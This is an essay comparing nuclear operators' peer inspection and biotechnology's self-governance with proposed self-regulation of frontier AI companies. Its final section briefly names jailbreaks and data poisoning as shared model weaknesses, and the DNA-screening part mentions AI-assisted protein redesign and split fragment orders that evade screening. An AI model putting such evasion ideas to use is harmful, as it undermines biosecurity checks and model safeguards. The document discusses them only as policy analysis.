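# Nuclear and biotechnology self-regulation compared with the governance of frontier AI companies

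## How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

Industry self-regulation means that the firms in an industry jointly write, monitor or enforce their own rules. Some schemes rest only on the firms' agreement. In others, known as backed self-regulation, a public authority can approve the rules or punish firms that break them. Two American examples are old enough to judge. Nuclear power companies set up a body to inspect their own plants in 1979, and molecular biologists wrote safety rules for their own experiments with recombined DNA in the 1970s. Leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now propose something similar for themselves.

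Whether the older experience transfers depends on the conditions that made those schemes work or fail. Seven matter most:

- a licensing regulator, which is a public body whose permission a firm needs to operate and which can withdraw it
- a small number of firms, so that each can watch the others
- shared fate, the condition in which one firm's accident seriously harms all firms in the industry
- safety that somebody can measure
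- commercial racing, which rewards the firm that skips a precaution
- open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify
- developers in many countries, some of them out of reach of any one national scheme

The first four were unusually strong in the nuclear industry, so it is the most favorable case for self-regulation and a sensible place to begin.

### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

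At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, an indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed. When the pumps ran short of water and began to shake, the operators feared an explosion and shut them off, which made things worse. Part of the core melted before a technician turned the pumps back on. The accident destroyed the reactor but injured nobody. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) reports that the escaping gas gave local residents no detectable radiation dose above background. The financial loss frightened the whole industry and its lenders.

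Two weeks later President Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually known as the Kemeny Commission after its chair, John Kemeny. Much of what it found concerned people and organizations. Blandford and May sort its recommendations under four themes that Joseph Rees identified in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the industry after the accident:

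- Management. Utility executives thought of a reactor as one more power station. They watched its output and left the difficult daily running to others.
- Rules. Operators faced a mountain of regulations and could come to believe that a plant which complied with them was safe. The training program at Three Mile Island did meet the standards of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. As Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported, the commission called those standards "shallow".
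- Experience. The valve failure had happened eleven times before, and nobody had spread the word across the industry.
- Professionalism. The commission thought the people running the plants fell short of it, and that operating standards had suffered.

The commission recommended self-regulation on top of tougher public regulation. It wanted a new regulatory agency to prescribe strict standards, but it added that compliance alone "does not guarantee safety", and that the industry must therefore "set and police its own standards of excellence". It also asked for independent evaluations of plants and for a network to share operating experience quickly between them.

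The commission named the "recently created" Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible vehicle, so the utilities had acted before its report came out. Blandford and May date INPO's creation to just two weeks after the accident. Accounts of the motive differ in emphasis. According to The Nation, the industry organized itself "to head off more onerous government action". INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) stresses a recognition that what any one utility does affects all the others. These accounts are broadly compatible, because a second accident would have brought more onerous government action against every operator, among other consequences.

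INPO is a nonprofit company in Atlanta. Every organization with a license to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since its founding. It had 27 members in 2007 and 22 in January 2025, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors they have, supply most of its operating budget of about $110 million. The board consists of INPO's chief executive and the chief executives of member companies, so the companies that INPO inspects also govern it. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry is meant to offset this, but its role is only advisory.

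INPO's first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had served under Hyman Rickover in the nuclear navy. The navy's reactors had an extraordinary safety record, and Blandford and May see the navy's influence in INPO's insistence that plants find and correct their own faults. But Wilkinson could not command utilities the way the navy commanded its crews. INPO "has no legal authority over the nuclear utilities", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. INPO had to rely on peer pressure and shared experience.

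### What happens in an inspection

INPO or its partners visit each plant about every two years. The details have changed, most of all in 2021, but INPO described much the same main steps in 2007 and 2025.

In 2007 a review team had 15 to 20 members, including INPO employees, senior reactor operators and other specialists on loan from rival utilities, someone from the host company, and an industry executive as adviser. Full reviews now use teams of 18 to 25 people and follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart. INPO makes smaller visits midway between full reviews, and a plant with a weaker record gets a bigger team. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Jim Ellis, a former head of INPO, told World Nuclear News, in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, that some 13,000 experts had taken part over the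 years. The loans are partly intended to spread ideas, which the borrowed engineers take back to their own companies.

Before the visit, the team studies the plant's data and watches staff at busy times, such as refueling shutdowns. On site, it examines operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, as well as issues that span departments, such as equipment reliability and how managers lead. The team also watches operating crews handle simulated emergencies.

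INPO evaluates plants against its performance objectives and criteria, a document it writes with the industry's help. The document describes excellent performance in broad terms and leaves each plant to decide how to achieve it. NRC inspectors check compliance with federal rules in specific areas, while INPO's objectives often go beyond those rules. For example, small leaks in the metal cladding of fuel rods can be well within the NRC's limits, but in 2005 the utilities set themselves a goal of no cladding failures.

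At the end, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. The written report lists strengths and areas for improvement. Team members often add spoken impressions that are too subjective to write down, in the hope of catching a problem before it appears in the plant's performance data. The chief executive also receives a rating for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin to nuclear safety). Plants rated 3 or 4 may have broad equipment problems, a weak habit of self-criticism or leaders who set low standards. In 2007 INPO said that no plant had received a 5 in more than a decade.

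The rating grew out of a comparison of stations that INPO prepared for its 1983 workshop for chief executives. It included a set of indicators for each station and a judgment of the station's overall performance. The board then approved giving every chief executive such a judgment privately after each evaluation, and a number eventually replaced the words. According to Rees, INPO's president later showed the assembled chief executives every plant's score at their annual meeting, so an executive with a bad plant sat among people whose business that plant could ruin. The meeting still takes place, and Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) reports that the NRC's chair, David Wright, joined a discussion there in November 2025.

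The utility then answers each area for improvement with specific commitments, which go into the final report, and later INPO teams check whether the fixes worked. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plant data continuously between visits. It sorts stations into three levels of attention and can place the worst under "special focus", where it can require recovery measures.

If a company resists, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and, if need be, to its board of directors. INPO can also have the company appear before INPO's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done so by 2007, though it noted that a suspended utility would find insurance harder to get. If INPO learns of a reportable breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported to the NRC, it also accepts a duty to make sure the NRC hears of it.

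### Training and shared experience

INPO runs several programs besides inspection, including the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which the industry founded in 1985 to raise and unify training standards. A plant must get its training programs accredited, including those for shift managers, reactor operators, maintenance technicians and chemistry staff. The utility first evaluates itself, then a team from INPO and other companies visits, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to grant accreditation.

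That board is more independent than INPO's own. According to INPO's 2007 description, each sitting board has five members, at most two of them from utilities, and the NRC nominates some of the people in the pool. In 2006 the board renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programs it reviewed and put the other 12, at two stations, on six months' probation. Both stations spent heavily on improvements and later won renewal. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet its training requirements but keeps the right to observe the board at work. This part of the industry's scheme comes closest to backed self-regulation in the full sense, because a private body's decision counts toward meeting a legal duty.

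Sharing operating experience most directly addresses the commission's complaint about the valve. Plants must report events and equipment faults to INPO, which screens the reports for anything that could happen elsewhere and sends out warnings. Around 2007 the industry was filing more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 per station. When one station found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which could have disabled the generator, other stations were able to inspect theirs before anything broke.

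INPO now grades its warnings in four levels. Members must act on the recommendations in the top two, and inspection teams check that they have. Plants must send INPO their most urgent reports within six business days. Operators don't need to be especially public-spirited to take part, since a warning from another plant is useful to the plant that receives it and costs it little. Blandford and May observe that the industry more readily adopted lessons from nuclear accidents when they also made plants more efficient than when they required immediate spending to guard against an uncertain disaster.

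### Rees's explanation

*Hostages of Each Other* still gives the fullest explanation of why competent, well-funded companies would submit to all this from a body that cannot fine them. Rees based the book on well over one hundred interviews and other research into an industry that had said little in public about its own reform.

After Three Mile Island, each operator understood that a bad accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them, so every company was hostage to the least careful one. This gave operators a reason to care how the others behaved, but Rees argues that it was not enough to make plants safe. INPO filled that gap by giving the industry a shared and fairly precise idea of what a responsible operator does, which Rees calls an industrial morality. It then put communal pressure on operators to meet that standard, through visiting peers, ratings and the disapproval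 of other chief executives. Over time the standards became part of how plants trained people and learned from mistakes, so safety no longer depended on people remembering the 1979 accident. Rees calls this arrangement communitarian regulation.

This explanation of the mechanism is persuasive. A chief executive can contest an NRC finding through lawyers, but it is much harder to dismiss the judgment of an engineer who runs the same kind of reactor elsewhere. The explanation also accounts for otherwise odd features, such as INPO borrowing hundreds of staff from competing operators when it could hire more inspectors.

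It is harder to say how much of the improvement in safety INPO caused. Plants certainly ran better, with the typical plant operating at 63 percent of capacity in the early 1980s and the median above 91 percent by 2007. But The Nation credits the government, since after the accident the NRC hired 146 inspectors, Congress and the president brought in harsher penalties, and the commission's budget grew. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk, gives much of the credit to probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates the odds of an accident from chains of small failures. Every American operator joined INPO and also came under the stricter NRC, so no group of plants had one without the other. Interviews can show how peer pressure felt and what people did in response, but they can't separate its effect from that of a bigger regulator.

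### Davis-Besse

After the Davis-Besse plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, shut down for routine refueling on February 16, 2002, workers found that corrosion had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which can corrode steel when it leaks. The lid was originally six inches thick, but in places only a stainless steel liner three-eighths of an inch thick remained to hold in the pressurized water. If the liner had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling system. Blandford and May add that the damage was close enough to the control rods to raise doubts about shutting the reactor down. The event ranks as a 3, a "serious incident", on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events.

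Blandford and May call it a management failure by the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, and by the NRC and INPO. There had been several signs of corrosion, but the people in charge did not act on them, probably because they put production first, and some of them also lied. In 2006 prosecutors obtained indictments against two former employees and a contractor over safety violations and a cover-up.

The NRC's task force found that reactors abroad had already had problems with similar nozzles in the vessel lid. Few people at the agency or in the American industry knew about these problems, and some of those who did had wrongly decided they did not apply to American plants. The task force made 51 recommendations, including better guidance for inspectors, and the NRC approved all but two.

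That finding is at least as damaging to INPO. The Kemeny Commission had wanted INPO, among other jobs, to pass on other plants' experience, and 23 years later this was the same kind of failure as the eleven earlier valve incidents. INPO's teams had also been visiting American plants regularly to judge how well managers ran them. INPO called Davis-Besse a "defining moment" and traced it to the plant's safety culture, meaning the habits that make safety the overriding priority. It had managers and supervisors at every American plant discuss the case, and it told plants to look for abnormal conditions that nobody could readily explain. In 2003 it began special visits to check for this kind of corrosion. It published a set of principles for safety culture in 2004 and added them to its inspection standards in May 2005.

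The response was quick and thorough, but it came only after the hole was found. Davis-Besse had also had a frightening failure in June 1985, when INPO was six years old. The plant lost its main and auxiliary feedwater, and a relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island. Operators had to run to locked basement rooms to get the pumps going. This failure counts less against INPO than the one in 2002, because a valve can stick however many warnings people have read.

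The events of 2002 undermine the idea that a private inspector and a public one give two independent chances to catch a problem. Both belonged to a national community that had discounted the foreign evidence. Both also relied heavily on what the plant's staff told them, so both failed when the staff hid the truth.

### Why the reports are secret

INPO does not publish its plant ratings or evaluation reports, and members may not share them outside their own companies. The main exception is the operators' mutual insurer, which can see them. NRC inspectors stationed at a plant may read the reports there. By 1991 their procedures required them to do so, and to confirm that INPO's results broadly matched their own and that the utility had reported any significant safety issue. GAO found that the inspectors could not take the reports away or base regulatory action on them.

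In 1982 INPO began sharing its event warnings with the NRC under an agreement between the two bodies. That summer the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's Critical Mass Energy Project requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC (1982) replied that its files included INPO's event reports. In 1984 it refused to release them, citing the act's exemption for confidential commercial information, according to Judge Harry Edwards's 1991 appeals court opinion in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The group sued. A district court twice ruled for the NRC, and the appeals court reversed it both times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).

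The full appeals court then reheard the case and in August 1992 ruled for secrecy. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) summarizes the court's rule that the exemption protects any commercial or financial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. The court protected INPO's information because INPO had shared more than the law required.

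The argument for keeping INPO's reports secret is that they draw on what plant employees say about their own workplace, and people speak less freely about a colleague's mistake or a manager's bad judgment if a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer might read it. The NRC had a similar worry, and told the courts that disclosure would create "antagonism" and make its own work less effective. Blandford and May accept the argument and call INPO a good balance, because the ratings stay private while the plants' performance, including every incident, is public.

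The argument against keeping INPO's ratings confidential is that outsiders have to take the system on trust. They cannot look up how INPO rated Davis-Besse in the years before 2002, which would be about the best available test of whether the ratings work. Reliance on operators' word had already drawn criticism in 1996, when the watchdog group POGO complained that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that plants said they had made.

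A private body's secrecy can also reduce what the public regulator publishes. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. But GAO did find that on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC had dropped a planned safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Operators still got the warning, but the public would have got it only if the NRC had published the notice. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so it dropped roughly one for every fifteen it published. One of the dropped notices concerned wrongly set relief valves at three plants.

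The candor argument is much stronger for evaluation reports, which depend on what employees will tell a visitor, than for these warnings. A warning about a relief valve depends mostly on facts that the plant must report to the NRC anyway, in documents anyone can read. GAO therefore left the evaluations alone and recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had addressed the same issues.

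## How biologists and DNA suppliers set their own rules

Molecular biologists set their own rules over a hazard that nobody had observed, whereas nuclear operators began inspecting one another after an accident wrecked a reactor.

DNA carries an organism's genes in a long sequence of four kinds of chemical units called bases. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different species, making recombinant DNA. A researcher can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides and may also make the protein that the gene encodes. Drug companies later used this method to produce human insulin in bacteria.

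The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned but did not finish. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Other strains live in the human gut, so Robert Pollack and other biologists feared that the altered bacteria could infect laboratory workers and give them cancer. Berg therefore put off the last step.

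### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have respected it. Few laboratories could do such work yet, and most of the scientists in them knew one another, so a violator would probably have had trouble publishing.

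In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast to decide how the work could resume. Most were biologists, with a few lawyers and physicians, and some journalists came to watch. Environmental groups, laboratory workers' unions and the towns around the laboratories had no part in the decision. The organizers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

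The participants agreed that every experiment should include containment in its design, and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment meant measures such as ventilated hoods, restricted entry and air pressure low enough that air flowed in and not out. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which offered some protection even if someone spilled a flask or left a door open.

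The conference sorted experiments into four levels of risk:

| Risk | Experiments at this level |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Biologists can assess the hazard and expect it to be very small, as when they join DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | The combination is new, but the evidence suggests that it will not make the host more harmful |
| Moderate | The result could well cause disease or ecological damage; this level included most cloning of DNA from warm-blooded animals, which may contain hidden viruses |
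| High | The harm to laboratory workers or the public could be severe |

The participants ruled out some experiments because they thought no existing precaution was good enough. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and large-scale work with organisms that could make harmful products.

### Federal guidelines with grants behind them

The conference could only make recommendations. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, had already created an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, which first met the day after Asilomar ended. In June 1976 NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the resulting guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar statement in several places.

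NIH ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary laboratory run with care, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks and treated exhaust air. It ranked bacterial hosts on a separate scale and specified which combination of laboratory and host each permitted experiment needed. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the guidelines also called for local committees. These Institutional Biosafety Committees review experiments at their own universities, which left most of the daily oversight to researchers' colleagues. A 1978 revision required the committees to include some members from outside the institution.

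NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. It could suspend or end the funding of a researcher who broke them and could also penalize the researcher's institution, which gave universities a reason to watch their staff. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the university's approval. NIH found that Cline had broken its rules, and he lost federal grants. Academic biologists thus had a form of self-regulation backed by NIH penalties, in which scientists proposed the rules and sat on the committees.

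Companies without NIH grants had no NIH funding to lose if they broke the guidelines. In 1980 NIH added a voluntary scheme that let companies submit projects for review while keeping their trade secrets confidential. Companies generally said that they followed the guidelines. They had good reasons to, since many of their scientists came from universities that already did so, and an accident at a company that had ignored the rules would have invited lawsuits and legislation. But NIH did not inspect companies, so the public had little evidence of compliance beyond the companies' own statements.

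### Cambridge, Congress and the 1986 framework

Cambridge, Massachusetts, did impose binding rules on companies. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. That July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and later extended the halt. It appointed a panel of residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with a few precautions beyond NIH's. The council put these into an ordinance that covered everyone doing the research in the city, whoever funded it. The panel's careful report is good evidence that people other than biologists could judge the matter.

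Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission with authority over private as well as public research. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills, and they had new evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to spread in people. Kennedy withdrew support for the commission that autumn, and none of the bills became law.

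NIH also relaxed its guidelines in response to evidence. In January 1978 virologists met at Ascot, England, and concluded that the hazard to the general public was too small to matter in practice. NIH loosened the rules at the end of that year and several times afterward. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment.

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to sell products and test altered organisms outdoors, but the existing rules had been written for laboratory work. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight of these products among existing agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration took food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture plants and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many microbes. The framework rests on the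 idea that a product's risk depends on its characteristics and use, not on whether it was made with recombinant DNA. NIH continued to oversee the research it funded.

No known outbreak has come from a recombinant organism escaping a laboratory. This is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because the original danger now seems to have been small. The history of the guidelines is better evidence that researchers will accept a pause that sets back their work if they expect the rules to loosen as they learn more.

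### What the conference left out

Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In his view, they were making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright and other critics added that the organizers had narrowed the question of who should control genetic engineering, and for what purposes, to a technical one about laboratory safety. Biologists were the natural experts on that narrower question. Once they had evidence that the organisms would not escape and spread, the debate was largely over, although this evidence had no bearing on weapons or on altering people.

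In the organizers' defense, a four-day meeting could not have settled the ethics of altering people, and the narrow agenda was probably necessary for any agreement. Berg and Maxine Singer, another organizer, argued twenty years later that scientists' openness and consensus had spared the field restrictive legislation. But the neglected subjects came up again. In 1984 a federal judge halted an outdoor trial of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, because NIH had approved it without properly studying the environmental effects. Deliberate misuse became a pressing concern when companies began selling made-to-order DNA.

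Those companies are also a closer parallel for AI developers than the biologists at Asilomar were. The biologists were scientists governing their own research. Most of them relied on public grants, and a pause delayed their work and perhaps meant losing credit for a discovery. Under industry self-regulation, a firm that takes a precaution can lose money and customers to a competitor that does not.

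### The gene-synthesis consortium

Gene-synthesis companies receive DNA sequences from customers, usually online, build the molecules chemically and ship them. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, New York, used synthetic DNA to make poliovirus without starting from live virus. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless because it was only 78 base pairs long, from a genome of about 185,000. Epstein and colleagues think it likely that suppliers took the story as a warning that a real misuse would hurt the entire industry. Nuclear operators began working together for a similar reason, since one operator's failure could hurt them all.

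The suppliers' first consortium formed that summer, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences. It was faster and cheaper than the methods many firms already used because no human expert reviewed the results, but it was also less thorough. Critics attacked the plan, and the two companies had withdrawn it by September. In November they joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol that kept human review.

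Under the protocol, a customer gives a name, institution, address, phone number and email, and the supplier checks the name against government lists. Software compares the order with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one public reference collection. It also translates the DNA into protein and compares that, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the software finds a match, a human expert accepts the order, rejects it or looks further into the customer. Members keep the records for eight years. The protocol, as quoted in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, lets them supply genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research."

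The five founders claimed about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity in their announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts its share at a majority of capacity. Shares of capacity overstate the protection that screening provides, because a customer with bad intentions needs only one small supplier that does not check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) counts companies instead, and sets a goal that more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030.

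### How well members screen, and what it costs

To join the consortium, a company must show that it can screen orders, but the consortium does not require another test afterward, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). By contrast, INPO's teams return to each reactor about every two years.

For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 organizations in late 2023. Fourteen were members of the consortium, and one was the consortium itself. No two companies seemed to screen in exactly the same way. The protocol then covered sequences of 200 bases or more, and some companies also checked much shorter ones. But most short single strands of DNA went unscreened, and only seven suppliers regularly or randomly tested whether their own systems worked. Few had a clear procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police, which Kane and Parker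 call perhaps the most pressing weakness they found.

Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which researchers ordered disguised pieces of DNA from which a laboratory could rebuild the 1918 influenza virus with fairly simple steps. Of 38 companies, 36 were willing to supply them, including 12 consortium members. The consortium replied that the suppliers knew the orders came from people linked to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that its members had screened correctly. This is a fair objection to part of the test, because a stranger might have faced harder questions and the result doesn't show how many of the 36 companies would have sold to one. The test does show that much can depend on the customer check when somebody disguises a sequence.

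Checking the customer is also the expensive part of screening. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite estimates that, for a gene-length order, screening the sequence costs £0.10 and establishing that the customer is legitimate costs £0.95, or £73 if the software flags the order. These sums are small compared with the cost of an epidemic, and many of the suppliers that Kane and Parker interviewed said much the same. But the price of DNA has fallen steadily while expert staff have not become cheaper, so screening takes a growing share of what a supplier earns. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* points out that this puts companies that screen at a worsening disadvantage against those that don't. Companies that skip the checks are free riders, which means they benefit from others'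 restraint without bearing its cost.

AI may reduce the disadvantage. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models and two human experts the same 41 customer profiles to check. The best model was right about whether to raise a flag 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for the experts. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including a human's final decision on the order but not any later correspondence with the customer. AI also helps people who want to evade screening. In 2025 a team that included Microsoft scientists used it to redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening tools missed them. The team then helped develop a software patch that caught all but 3 percent.

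### The rules in 2026

For most of the consortium's existence, the US government only offered voluntary guidance, which the Department of Health and Human Services published in 2010 and broadened in 2023. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared their own compliance, but President Trump ordered its replacement in May 2025.

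The replacement came on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it works. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- run every order of 50 bases or more through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
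- verify its customers
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, so certification will no longer depend on a company's own claims. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The penalty is the loss of federal funding, as it was under the NIH guidelines fifty years earlier. A violator can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The penalty affects suppliers indirectly, because they want to keep their federally funded customers. As in 1976, private laboratories are not covered. They may still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

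Biosecurity researchers welcomed the policy but saw other problems with it, several of which 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a buyer could order many fragments shorter than 50 bases from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

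Other governments have not gone much further. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary and New Zealand's bill has stalled. China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI take part in the consortium. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act, the strongest of these measures, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

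In the United States, two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend compulsory screening to private customers. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. The first consortium had already wanted sensible regulation in place before a disaster, but the endorsement is still significant because these companies have long experience of voluntary screening. They also have a commercial interest in a law, since it would impose the same costs on competitors that skip the checks. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb those costs more easily and could use regulation to entrench themselves. They recommend public NIST standards and a larger market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers would not have to build their own systems.

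## The case for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

DNA suppliers screened orders voluntarily for about seventeen years before the US government backed the practice with a penalty. Leading AI companies hope to move from voluntary to enforced rules much faster. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found their own standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two of the executives who argue hardest for common rules, want the law to make such rules compulsory later.

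### The argument

Most of the people who best understand the newest models are the ones who train them, and testing those models takes a lot of computing power. Hassabis argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that a standards body therefore needs substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract top researchers and run large-scale tests.

The federal government has struggled to staff its own testing office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its original choice for the job because that person had worked at Anthropic. If experience at a leading AI company counts against candidates for government jobs, a private body will find it easier to hire them. INPO gets a similar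 advantage from the engineers it borrows.

Proponents also argue that companies can revise rules faster than legislatures can. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the progress of AI models, which in four years went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Hassabis wants a standards body to update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and to drop those that have become too easy, a pace Congress could not match. But the history of recombinant DNA supports only part of this argument. NIH, a federal agency, also revised its guidelines quickly, so the speed may come more from using guidelines instead of statutes than from having companies write the rules instead of agencies.

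A voluntary body can also start before a law exists. In June 2026 the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company negotiated their release for two and a half weeks without an established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to release its next model only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Companies thus have a selfish reason to want standards, because they can plan for a known test more easily than for a sudden order. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing system, and Kahn thinks a self-regulatory body may be the closest thing to regulation it will accept.

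Each company could hire experts and update its own policy without a joint body. The best argument for one is probably that companies compete, and a common standard delays every company's models, not only those of the most careful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, although fear of antitrust action may deter companies from trying.

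### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already have one joint institution, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. McKay reports in *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director* that they later chose Chris Meserole to run it and launched a $10 million fund for independent safety research. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum.

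In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information, after about a year of work by their lawyers and technical experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data that a model learns from)
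- threats from people who try to gain unauthorized access to a model or tamper with it
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously

Sharing is voluntary. At first, only members could take part, and the agreement covered only serious risks to national security and public safety.

In its *Progress Update* on the first year, published in February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used what they learned to make their models safer. The Forum had also used this material to prepare guidance and test data for biological and cybersecurity questions that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing information with frontier AI companies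 outside the Forum, and to set up more channels to governments where needed.

This resembles INPO's system for sharing operating experience and has the same advantage. A company that hears about a new jailbreak can protect its own model before anyone uses the jailbreak against it. But reporting to INPO is compulsory, whereas the Forum's members decide what to share. The update also gives no example of a warning that led to a particular fix, and no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many reports the companies exchanged.

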